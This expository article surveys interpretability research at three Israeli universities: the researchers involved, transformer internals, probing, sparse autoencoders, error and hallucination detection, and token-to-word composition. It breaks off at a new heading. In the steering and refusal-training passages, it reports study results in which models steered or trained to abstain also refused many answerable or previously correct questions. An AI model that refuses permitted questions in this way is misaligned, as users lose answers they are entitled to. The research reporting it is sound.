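# Interpretability and Model-Internals Research at the Technion, Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University

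## Who studies the insides of language models at these three universities?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how its internal computations produce its output. A language model such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. Engineers choose its design and training data, and an algorithm then adjusts its parameters, which can number in the trillions, to improve its predictions. No one writes down the resulting procedure. In *How AI language models 'think'*, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University compares the models to infants, who take in enormous amounts of information every day while nobody can directly observe what they know.

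Several groups at the Technion in Haifa, Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem study the insides of language models. Most of their leaders come from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. Only two of the ten researchers below, Yonatan Belinkov and Geva, describe the insides of models as their main subject. It is one of several interests for the others, and a marginal one for a few of them.

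### The people

Belinkov is an associate professor at the Technion's Taub Faculty of Computer Science. His doctoral thesis at MIT analysed the internal representations of machine translation and speech recognition networks, according to his older Technion home page. He then held a postdoctoral post at Harvard, and returned there on sabbatical from the Technion in 2025–26 as a visiting scholar at the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. Lang (2025), in *Kempner Institute Welcomes Yonatan Belinkov and Daphna Weinshall as Visiting Scholars*, quotes him as wanting to scale interpretability up to "more realistic use cases". According to the Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), the problems he is working on include detecting when a model is about to give a false answer and deleting private or dangerous information from it. In the abstract of a Harvard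 talk, *AI Interpretability*, he wrote that interpretability research has had little impact on the shortcomings of the models it studies.

Roi Reichart directs a separate NLP group at the Technion, in the Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences. The Technion's *Reichart Roi* page lists causally inspired methods for interpreting models among his research subjects. Researchers use such methods to test, for instance, whether a model's rating of a restaurant would change if the reviewer had complained about the service but the rest of the review had stayed the same.

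Geva has been a senior lecturer, roughly an assistant professor, at Tel Aviv University since 2023, according to the university's *Dr. Mor Pipek* page (Pipek is her other surname). She studied bioinformatics and investigated cyberattacks in industry before receiving her doctorate in 2022. She has held postdoctoral posts at Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, and the university's *Dr. Mor Geva* page also lists a visiting position at Google Research. Her lab studies how models encode knowledge in their parameters and retrieve it.

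Amir Globerson, a machine learning theorist, moved from the Hebrew University to Tel Aviv University in 2015 and has also been a research scientist at Google since 2017, according to his Google Research page. Some of his recent work is on the theory of transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. He and his co-authors study how large a transformer must be to solve a given problem, even one as simple as counting how often a token occurs in a string. Jonathan Berant, an associate professor, works on question answering and on tasks that need several steps of inference. According to his home page, he is on leave at Google in Seattle and will take no students until summer 2026.

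Lior Wolf is a professor at Tel Aviv University and, according to Mobileye's *Prof. Lior Wolf* page, executive vice president for humanoids at the driver-assistance company. Much of his published work is on images, speech and error-correcting codes, but he also has a long line of papers on explaining transformers, including two from 2021 with Hila Chefer and Shir Gur. *Backward Lens*, a later paper he co-wrote with Belinkov and Geva, won a best-paper award at EMNLP 2024, a leading NLP conference.

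The Hebrew University does less of this research. Roy Schwartz, an associate professor, spent 2016 to 2020 at Ai2 and the University of Washington. In a 2025 talk, *On the Secret Language of Large Language Models*, he described regularities in the vectors that models use in place of words. For example, the vector for a plural noun splits into one for the noun and one for plurality. His lab gives at least as much attention to making models cheaper and more energy-efficient and to improving evaluation. Gabriel Stanovsky, to judge by his *Publications* page, mostly tests models from the outside, for gender bias in translation or sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. Omri Abend is an associate professor of both computer science and cognitive science, according to the university's *Omri Abend* page. His publications of 2025 and 2026 deal with child language acquisition, content moderation and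 models' failure to rank conflicting instructions, and little of that work requires examining a model's internals.

Amnon Shashua has the loosest connection to this research, largely through Wolf, his former doctoral student. He has held the Sachs Chair in Computer Science at the Hebrew University since 2007 but is better known to the public as the founder of Mobileye. In July 2026 he announced that he would step down as Mobileye's chief executive once the board finds a successor, Ynetnews reported in *Mobileye founder Amnon Shashua to step down as CEO after 27 years*. He had also retired as chairman of AI21 Labs, the AI company he cofounded, and now spends most of his time on a newer venture, according to Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026).

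### Whose work it is

Calling all this work an "Israeli contribution" requires some care, because some of it was published under Google affiliations. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how a model retrieves a fact. Geva now runs a lab in Tel Aviv, but the paper lists her and two co-authors at Google DeepMind. The fourth author, Globerson, is listed under both Tel Aviv University and Google Research, and all four gave Google e-mail addresses.

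Some researchers have also been affiliated with both Tel Aviv University and Ai2. Mor Geva's profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, describes her as both an Ai2 researcher and a Tel Aviv doctoral candidate, with past internships at Ai2, Google and Microsoft. A paper from such a period could carry the name of the university, Ai2 or both, even if the same people did the work. dblp, a computer science bibliography, likewise lists Jonathan Berant under both the university and Ai2 in Tel Aviv.

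American universities are the other large partner. Gat, a master's student under Reichart, lists a paper at NeurIPS 2022 (a major machine learning conference) with eight authors. Four were at the Technion, three at Stanford and one at both Stanford and Ghent. All eight contributed equally and put their names in alphabetical order, so the paper can't sensibly be assigned to one country.

Researchers also collaborate and move between universities within Israel. Yoav Goldberg, Shauli Ravfogel and Yanai Elazar, all associated with Bar-Ilan University near Tel Aviv, often write papers with the groups above. Elazar did his doctorate at Bar-Ilan, was a postdoc at Ai2 and the University of Washington, and is now an assistant professor at Bar-Ilan. The research database of IUCC, the Israeli universities' joint computing centre, lists a 2024 paper he wrote with Stanovsky and others under both the Hebrew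 University and Bar-Ilan. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), has a corresponding author at Oxford, and 4 of its 27 authors give Israeli affiliations: two at Tel Aviv, one at the Technion and one at Bar-Ilan. The affiliations printed on papers are the best available guide, but they describe people's careers and don't show that an Israeli institution produced the result.

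### How a transformer computes

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models that Geva and colleagues studied, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the embedding matrix, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The version of GPT-2 in their study has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

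The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is its hidden state. A layer adds to the hidden state and leaves what was already there in place:

x_l = x_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

Here x_l is the hidden state after layer l, a_l is the output of that layer's attention heads and m_l is the output of its MLP layer. (Geva and colleagues leave out bias terms and normalisation for brevity, and the formulas here follow them.) Written out from the bottom of the stack to the last layer L, the final hidden state is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added:

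x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Much interpretability work relies on this running sum. Every component adds its output to the same vector, so a researcher can isolate one component's term, delete it, or read the total partway through the model. But each layer computes its contribution from the total so far, so deleting an early term also changes the later ones.

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to later ones. For the token at position r, the head computes a weight A_rc for every position c up to and including r. These weights are never negative and sum to one. The head then multiplies the hidden state at each of those positions by a fixed matrix, W_VO, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

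output at r = sum over c of A_rc · (x_c W_VO)

To get the weights, the head computes a "query" vector from position r and a "key" vector from each position c, and scores each c by the dot product of the two. The scores are scaled and then turned into weights by a function called softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Positions after r get a score of minus infinity and therefore a weight of exactly zero, so no information flows back from later text. Every layer has many heads, and a_l is the sum of their outputs.

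Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. When a model continues the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it makes that prediction at the last word. Anything it has computed at the position of "Music" must reach the last word through attention.

An MLP layer, by contrast, processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector h by one large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second large matrix. The same calculation is easier to interpret as a sum over neurons:

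m = sum over k of σ(u_k · h) · v_k

Neuron k has an input vector u_k and an output vector v_k. When h points in much the same direction as u_k, their dot product is large and the neuron adds a large multiple of v_k to the hidden state; otherwise it adds little. Researchers can compare an MLP layer to a memory because each neuron pairs a pattern with a response.

### Reading a hidden state through the vocabulary

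After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a prediction. It multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax to the resulting scores. In some models E is the embedding matrix again, and in others it is a separate matrix. Vocabulary projection applies the same step early, to a hidden state from a layer in the middle:

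p_l = softmax(E x_l)

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the vocabulary had only three tokens, with the rows (1, 1) for "Marvel", (1, 0) for "armor" and (−1, 0) for "Paris". A hidden state of (2, 1) gives scores of 3, 2 and −2, which softmax converts into probabilities of about 73% for "Marvel", 27% for "armor" and 0.5% for "Paris".

Real cases are similar but noisier. Geva and colleagues found that the top tokens for GPT-2's layer 40 hidden state at the end of "Iron Man" included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, armor, Tony and Stark, but also 3, 2 and 2020. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the list had Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok. So the projection gives a list of associations, some of them wrong, that someone still has to interpret. Training also fits the output matrix to final hidden states, so earlier vectors may not be readable through it.

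### Probes, causal interventions and features

Unlike vocabulary projection, a probe has to be trained. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hidden states carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. She runs thousands of sentences through the model, saves the hidden states at one layer, labels each one singular or plural, and trains a small classifier on them. The simplest kind learns a vector w and a number b, and classifies a hidden state x as plural when w · x + b is positive. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

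A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information. The hidden state may carry grammatical number as a by-product that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

A causal intervention directly tests whether a model uses particular internal information. The researcher changes an internal value while the model runs and measures how the output changes. Geva and colleagues, for example, set chosen attention scores to minus infinity over several neighbouring layers, which stops the last token from drawing on the subject's tokens, and compared the probability of the answer before and after. They also replaced the output of the attention heads or the MLP layers with zeros, ten consecutive layers at a time. If the probability barely changes, the blocked route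 was not essential to the answer. A large drop means the route probably mattered, but part of the drop may occur because the intervention put the model into a state that did not occur in training.

Both methods leave open what a researcher should look for inside the vector. In a paper for the ACL 2026 conference, Shafran, Geiger and Geva describe identifying the right units of analysis as a central goal of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many respond to several unrelated patterns, a property called polysemanticity. The usual alternative is the feature, a direction in the model's internal space that stands for a recognisable concept. A direction can combine many neurons, and a model can represent more features than its hidden state has dimensions if only a few are active at a time.

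A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions without deciding on the concepts beforehand. It is a small network that takes a hidden state x, computes a long list of strengths f_1, f_2 and so on, and rebuilds x from them:

x ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + …

The vectors d_1, d_2, d_3 are the candidate features. In the standard version, training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty drives most strengths to zero, so each hidden state becomes a combination of a few features. People or another model then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strong. The method has known problems, which Barez and colleagues discuss over several pages of their survey. Some features never become active, some are near-duplicates of others, and retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start can yield a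 different set.

### Two roots

These tools come from two research communities that for some years had little to do with each other. One was NLP, where researchers began around 2016 to train probes on the networks then used for translation and other language tasks, to test whether a layer's hidden states revealed syntactic categories, semantic roles or the length of the sentence. Barez and colleagues count Belinkov's work of 2017 in this line and date its best years to 2016–2019. The other was the "circuits" programme, which grew out of research on image networks. Chris Olah and colleagues published feature visualisations in the online journal *Distill* from 2017, and by 2020 they were arguing that a network consists of interpretable features joined into understandable algorithms. A circuit, in this sense, is a small subset of a model's components and connections that suffices for a given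 task. Olah and his collaborators then extended the programme to language models, other groups followed, and researchers from both communities increasingly adopted the name mechanistic interpretability. The 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues draws on both communities. Its questions about facts come from NLP, and they credit its method of knocking out connections to a circuits study by Kevin Wang and colleagues and to the way geneticists work out what a gene does.

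## What can a probe read from a model, and does a model know when it is wrong?

The machine translation networks of 2017 learned from pairs of sentences, without being given rules of grammar. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, tested whether such networks learned grammar anyway. They trained a translation network, froze its parameters and trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the network's vector for that word. They used the probe's accuracy to measure how much grammar the vectors held.

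The probe's accuracy depended on how the network read words. On hand-labelled Arabic text, the probe tagged 80% of words correctly when an Arabic–English network treated each word as a unit, and 94% when the network built words from characters. In an Arabic–Hebrew network, using characters raised accuracy by about 38 points for words that had never appeared in training. This makes sense because Arabic marks definite nouns with a prefix and many plurals with a suffix. In two-layer networks, the first layer's vectors gave better tagging than the second's, although adding the second layer improved the translations. Belinkov and colleagues took this to mean that lower layers represent word structure while higher layers focus more on meaning.

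They also found, less predictably, that the vectors for Arabic words held more information about Arabic grammar when the network translated into English than when it translated into Hebrew, whose grammar is much closer to Arabic's. The English network may have translated better, but doing a task well doesn't guarantee that the vectors hold more grammatical information. A network they trained to copy Arabic sentences did so almost perfectly, and its vectors were worse for tagging.

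Later work extended the approach from layers to individual neurons. Barez and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Dalvi and others that used a trained probe's weights to find the neurons that carry a concept.

### What a high score leaves open

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews criticisms of the probing method. Belinkov asks whether a
hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 would be high or low. One possible comparison is a probe trained on the same network with random parameters. Several studies found that such probes extract a good deal of information, so a respectable score may have little to do with what the network learned in training.

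The probe may also learn the task by itself. It could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, for instance, and never draw on anything the network worked out about the sentence. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

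selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. The 2017 translation study used a small neural network, though its authors reported similar trends with a linear probe. Most probes in the rest of this section are linear.

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap would make the probe very unselective, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the vectors can't help a probe learn random labels, since a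 vector that identifies the word already contains everything the control task requires.

Researchers still use the idea, often with controls designed for a specific problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Success depends partly on how early in the chain the state occurs, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control.

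Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. In an experiment that Belinkov describes in his survey, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors.

*Amnesic probing*, a method from Yanai Elazar and colleagues at Bar-Ilan, tests causally whether a model uses a property such as part of speech. It removes the property from the hidden state and measures how much the model's word predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that high probe accuracy did not mean that a model used the information for its main task. However, removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it, so the change in predictions may come from losing those.

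### Where in an answer does an error show?

Probes are best known today for detecting hallucinations, a word that usually refers to plausible but false statements. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any error a model makes, including mistakes in arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. Five of the seven authors are at the Technion, and the others are at Google Research and Apple.

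Orgad and colleagues gave questions from ten datasets to four models, two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, without limiting the length of their answers. They labelled each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the label from a single hidden state. Earlier studies had usually taken this state from the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues also tried the tokens that state the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They used another language model to find these tokens.

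They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are some of the results for the instruction-tuned Mistral model on trivia questions (TriviaQA), on sentences with ambiguous pronouns that test for gender bias (Winobias) and on arithmetic (Math):

| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
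|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The signal is fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It fades as the answer begins, peaks at the exact answer and rises somewhat again near the end. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the best probe reached 0.83, 0.93 and 0.95, but its advantage over the other methods was smaller on all three datasets. The lowest token score, which doesn't require hidden states, reached 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.89 on Math.

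A probe that detected falsehood in general should work on any kind of question. To test this, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tried them on the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, but the test was lenient because it counted a probe that was reliably wrong as a success, in case the signal had merely changed sign. On these other datasets, the probes scored little higher than the best method based on output probabilities. They transferred well mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

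The authors conclude that models have several "skill-specific" encodings of truthfulness and no universal one. The same result could arise if each probe detects something that happens to accompany correct answers in one kind of task, rather than truthfulness itself. Either way, a detector trained on trivia may be unreliable on arithmetic.

### Hidden knowledge

Orgad and colleagues also used their probe to choose among 30 answers a model had given to the same question. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, and by as much as 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. If a probe can pick out the right answer when the model usually gives a wrong one, the model may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal.

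Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, a Technion and Google Research paper, gave this idea a definition. They first define knowledge relative to some method of scoring answers. For a given question, take every pair of a correct and a plausible incorrect answer:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

An external scoring method may use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal one may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

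One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight correct-wrong pairs. Scoring answers by how likely Google's Gemma 2 9B was to write them put "BMW" far ahead and gave a K of 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 5/8. A probe on the hidden states ranked all eight pairs correctly.

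The full study used about 1,700 questions that are hard to guess and have a single right answer, on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Their internal method was a linear probe that read the question together with a candidate answer. They trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, using one right and one wrong answer for each. They compared it with three external methods: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true.

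The probe outperformed the external methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four question types. Its K was on average 40% higher in relative terms than the best external method's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 7 to 9% of questions, depending on the criterion, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

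Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list would have raised it to 32.0%, so most of the possible gain can't be achieved by choosing among sampled answers alone.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on labelled examples while the external methods had no training. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external method, and the researchers could test only three. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking the model to check an answer worked much better than the other two external methods, and a better method might shrink the gap further. Still, the probe has to rank answers to the same question, so it can't succeed just by detecting which questions are hard.

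### Confident errors about known facts

If models were always unsure when they were wrong, low output probabilities would reveal their errors and probes would be unnecessary. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) at the Technion, the Hebrew University and Oxford looked for cases where models are wrong but confident.

The researchers started with questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. They then asked the same questions after a short preamble. In one version, the user sounds like a child who needs help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test, and Bob answers the questions. When the model gave a wrong answer, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next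 most likely token's, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made models more confident in their errors. In the child setting, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

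For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the confident errors found in either setting appeared in both, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so these cases aren't just noise. Methods that make a model abstain when it is unsure missed many of these errors.

One objection to the Alice and Bob prompt is that it describes Alice as the smarter student and says Bob only needs to pass, so a model answering as Bob might well write a plausible wrong answer. The child's request gives no such hint. Ordinary context can also displace a known answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and others in which six models, given a passage along with a question, abandoned the answer from their training in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant.

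The evidence from Simhi and colleagues, which is about outputs, shows that certainty is an incomplete guide to error, but not that hidden states would be a better one. A later paper, *HACK* (2025), sorts hallucinations by both certainty and knowledge, which at least distinguishes a confident mistake about a known fact from a guess.

### Questions that a text cannot answer

Sometimes a model only has to detect that it lacks information. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), all at Tel Aviv University, studied this in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, using questions about a given passage, some of which the passage does not answer.

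They did not train a classifier in the usual way. At each layer, and at each of several token positions just before the model's reply, they averaged the hidden states for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

v = mean(h, unanswerable) − mean(h, answerable)

This gave them many candidate directions. They added each one to the hidden states of new examples and chose the one that most increased the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable". They had prompted the model to write "unanswerable" when the passage was insufficient. To classify a new question, they took the dot product of its hidden state with the chosen direction (scaled to length one) and compared the result with a threshold.

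When Llama 3 8B was tested on questions from the same dataset, the direction had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 83.7%, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary trained classifier. But the direction transferred better than the classifier to all but one of the four datasets. On other datasets, the classifier's recall, the share of unanswerable questions it identified, fell by an average of 30.2% over the two models tested, while the direction's fell by 7.4%. Resetting the threshold for each dataset removed most of the direction's remaining loss.

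This signal probably transfers, when truthfulness probes mostly don't, partly because all four datasets pose the same kind of task. Orgad and colleagues also found transfer between similar tasks. Another likely reason is that the model is given the passage and needs no facts from memory. The directions did worse on other kinds of unanswerable questions. With new thresholds, they scored 59 to 62% on questions that rest on a false assumption and 71 to 79% on questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as a lack of scientific consensus.

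Lavi and colleagues then used the direction to steer the models (a later section covers steering). At the highest strength, the models declined to answer 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction clearly affects whether a model abstains, which is not surprising because they had selected it for that effect. This result does not show that the model uses the direction to judge whether the passage is sufficient.

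### Does a model have special access to its own errors?

A probe that predicts errors may only be detecting hard questions, in which case the hidden states of a different model should work just as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports evidence for this. After training on records of right and wrong answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B did. When given the questions without the answers, the two models did about equally well.

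Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons hide something. They are at the Technion and IBM Research, with Belinkov also listed at Harvard. They trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's hidden states, and others read another model's. The two kinds did about equally well for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics.

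This did not settle the question, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed is therefore also a good predictor of whether Llama will. So Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

On these questions, a model's own hidden states predicted the correctness of its factual answers better than other models' hidden states did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small. With a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, added to the comparison, the advantage for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC averaged over layers, and up to 0.081 at the best layer. It was absent in the early layers and grew from roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. In mathematics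 there was no advantage at any depth, and on one dataset the other models' hidden states usually did better.

This is the most careful test of self-knowledge here, and its result is modest. Models seem to carry some private information about whether they will get a fact right, but most of what a probe reads is about the question. Ashuach and colleagues think the private part reflects whether the particular model retrieved the fact from memory, which is not the same as whether the answer is true.

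### Truth or recall?

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), based in Singapore and at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, centre their argument on this distinction. They argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on what it has stored about a subject, which it can do and still be wrong. For example, a model may use Barack Obama's strong association with Chicago to say correctly that he lived there, or incorrectly that he was born there, and the two internal computations may look much the same. The computation looks different when the model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland.

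To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change exceeded the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained probes to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. The best probe for Llama had an AUC of 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.69 on associated ones. The probability of the answer had an AUC of 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on associated ones, which is no better than chance.

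The researchers also trained Llama to refuse questions that it had got wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new associated errors. Associated errors are a minority of all errors but matter more for well-known subjects. In the group of most popular subjects, 14% of responses were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors.

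The paper's sorting of errors partly favours its conclusion. It classed errors as associated when they depended on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so some internal similarity was inevitable. The paper acknowledges this, and reports that altering the hidden states of the subject and of the last token gave the same pattern. A second problem is that its strongest probe read the last layer at the final token, where the model is about to produce the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues had found a stronger signal at the answer itself, usually in the middle to later layers. The score of 0.69 is still well above chance, so some difference between true and associated answers remains.

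The other studies support both sides. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise types of error. The probes had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 at identifying questions on which a model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at identifying those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. This gap is expected if hidden states mostly reflect recall. The Volvo example is evidence against that view, because the model associated "BMW" most strongly with the question, yet the probe ranked it below "Volvo". On balance, recall explains more of the evidence, including the poor transfer between tasks and the lack of self-knowledge in mathematics. But it probably doesn't explain all of the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

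Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers by their association with the subject. Neither study did both, so a direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could collect questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, and match each true answer with a false one that depends equally strongly on the subject. A probe would then rank the two answers using the hidden states at the answer tokens. If hidden states track only recall, the probe should do little better than chance. If they also track truth, it should do clearly better and keep some of that advantage on question types absent from its training data.

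Such a test would still be correlational. Ashuach and colleagues suggest intervening on the direction their probes found to see whether this changes how often the model is right. Fewer errors would not be enough evidence, because a model that refuses more questions also makes fewer errors. It would be more informative if the model changed a wrong answer to the right one, such as Chicago to Honolulu.

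## How does a language model store and recall a fact?

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model must first treat the separate tokens of "Beats Music" as the name of one company. It must then recall what it learned about that company in training and select the owner from the things it associates with the name. Researchers at the Hebrew University and Tel Aviv University have studied all of these steps, but in different models and with different methods, so no single experiment traces the whole process.

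### How do tokens become a name?

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking up rarer ones. "Unhappiness", for example, may become "un", "h" and "appiness". In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model puts these pieces back together. All four authors, including Schwartz, are at the Hebrew University.

The researchers gave Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, English words of two to four tokens and nonsense words made by shuffling the tokens of real ones. A simple classifier then labelled each word as real or nonsense by comparing the hidden state of its last token with its four nearest neighbours. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13, but it reached only 61% when it used the second-to-last token. The earlier tokens of a real word also often occur together, so the classifier was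 probably detecting a finished word rather than just a familiar sequence.

The researchers then tested whether the hidden state identifies the particular word. They split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state of the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. When they added typos instead, the closest match was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

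Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes, which a later section returns to. They inserted the hidden state of the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's hidden state produced the right word.

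Attention appears to gather a word's tokens first. In two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90%. The MLP layers then produced outputs that matched the whole word, a few layers before the hidden state did. To test whether these outputs mattered, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

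That result is partly circular, because they measured the damage with the same kind of projection they had used to choose the outputs. A second test avoids this problem. The model named the capitals of 95% of countries when their names were whole, and 88% when the names were split in two. Random deletions reduced this to 74%, and deleting the outputs that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. Some of the damage is therefore general, but most comes from losing the country's name.

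When all this happens is less clear. Busigin and Pinter (2026) of Ben-Gurion University, in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, also studied Llama 2 7B and placed English word formation at layer 1. Attention brings in a signal from the earlier pieces, and the MLP layer combines it with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter swapped internal values between paired inputs, whereas Kaplan and colleagues mostly looked for the layer at which the word becomes readable. Both could be right if the model forms the word at layer 1 in a format that projection can't read until several layers later.

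"Beats Music" is a name of two words, so the model also has to combine them to identify the company. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Neil Young", information about the individual tokens fades in the early layers. This would be expected if the model treats the whole name as one item. The hidden state at "Music" would then represent the company rather than music.

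### MLP layers as memories

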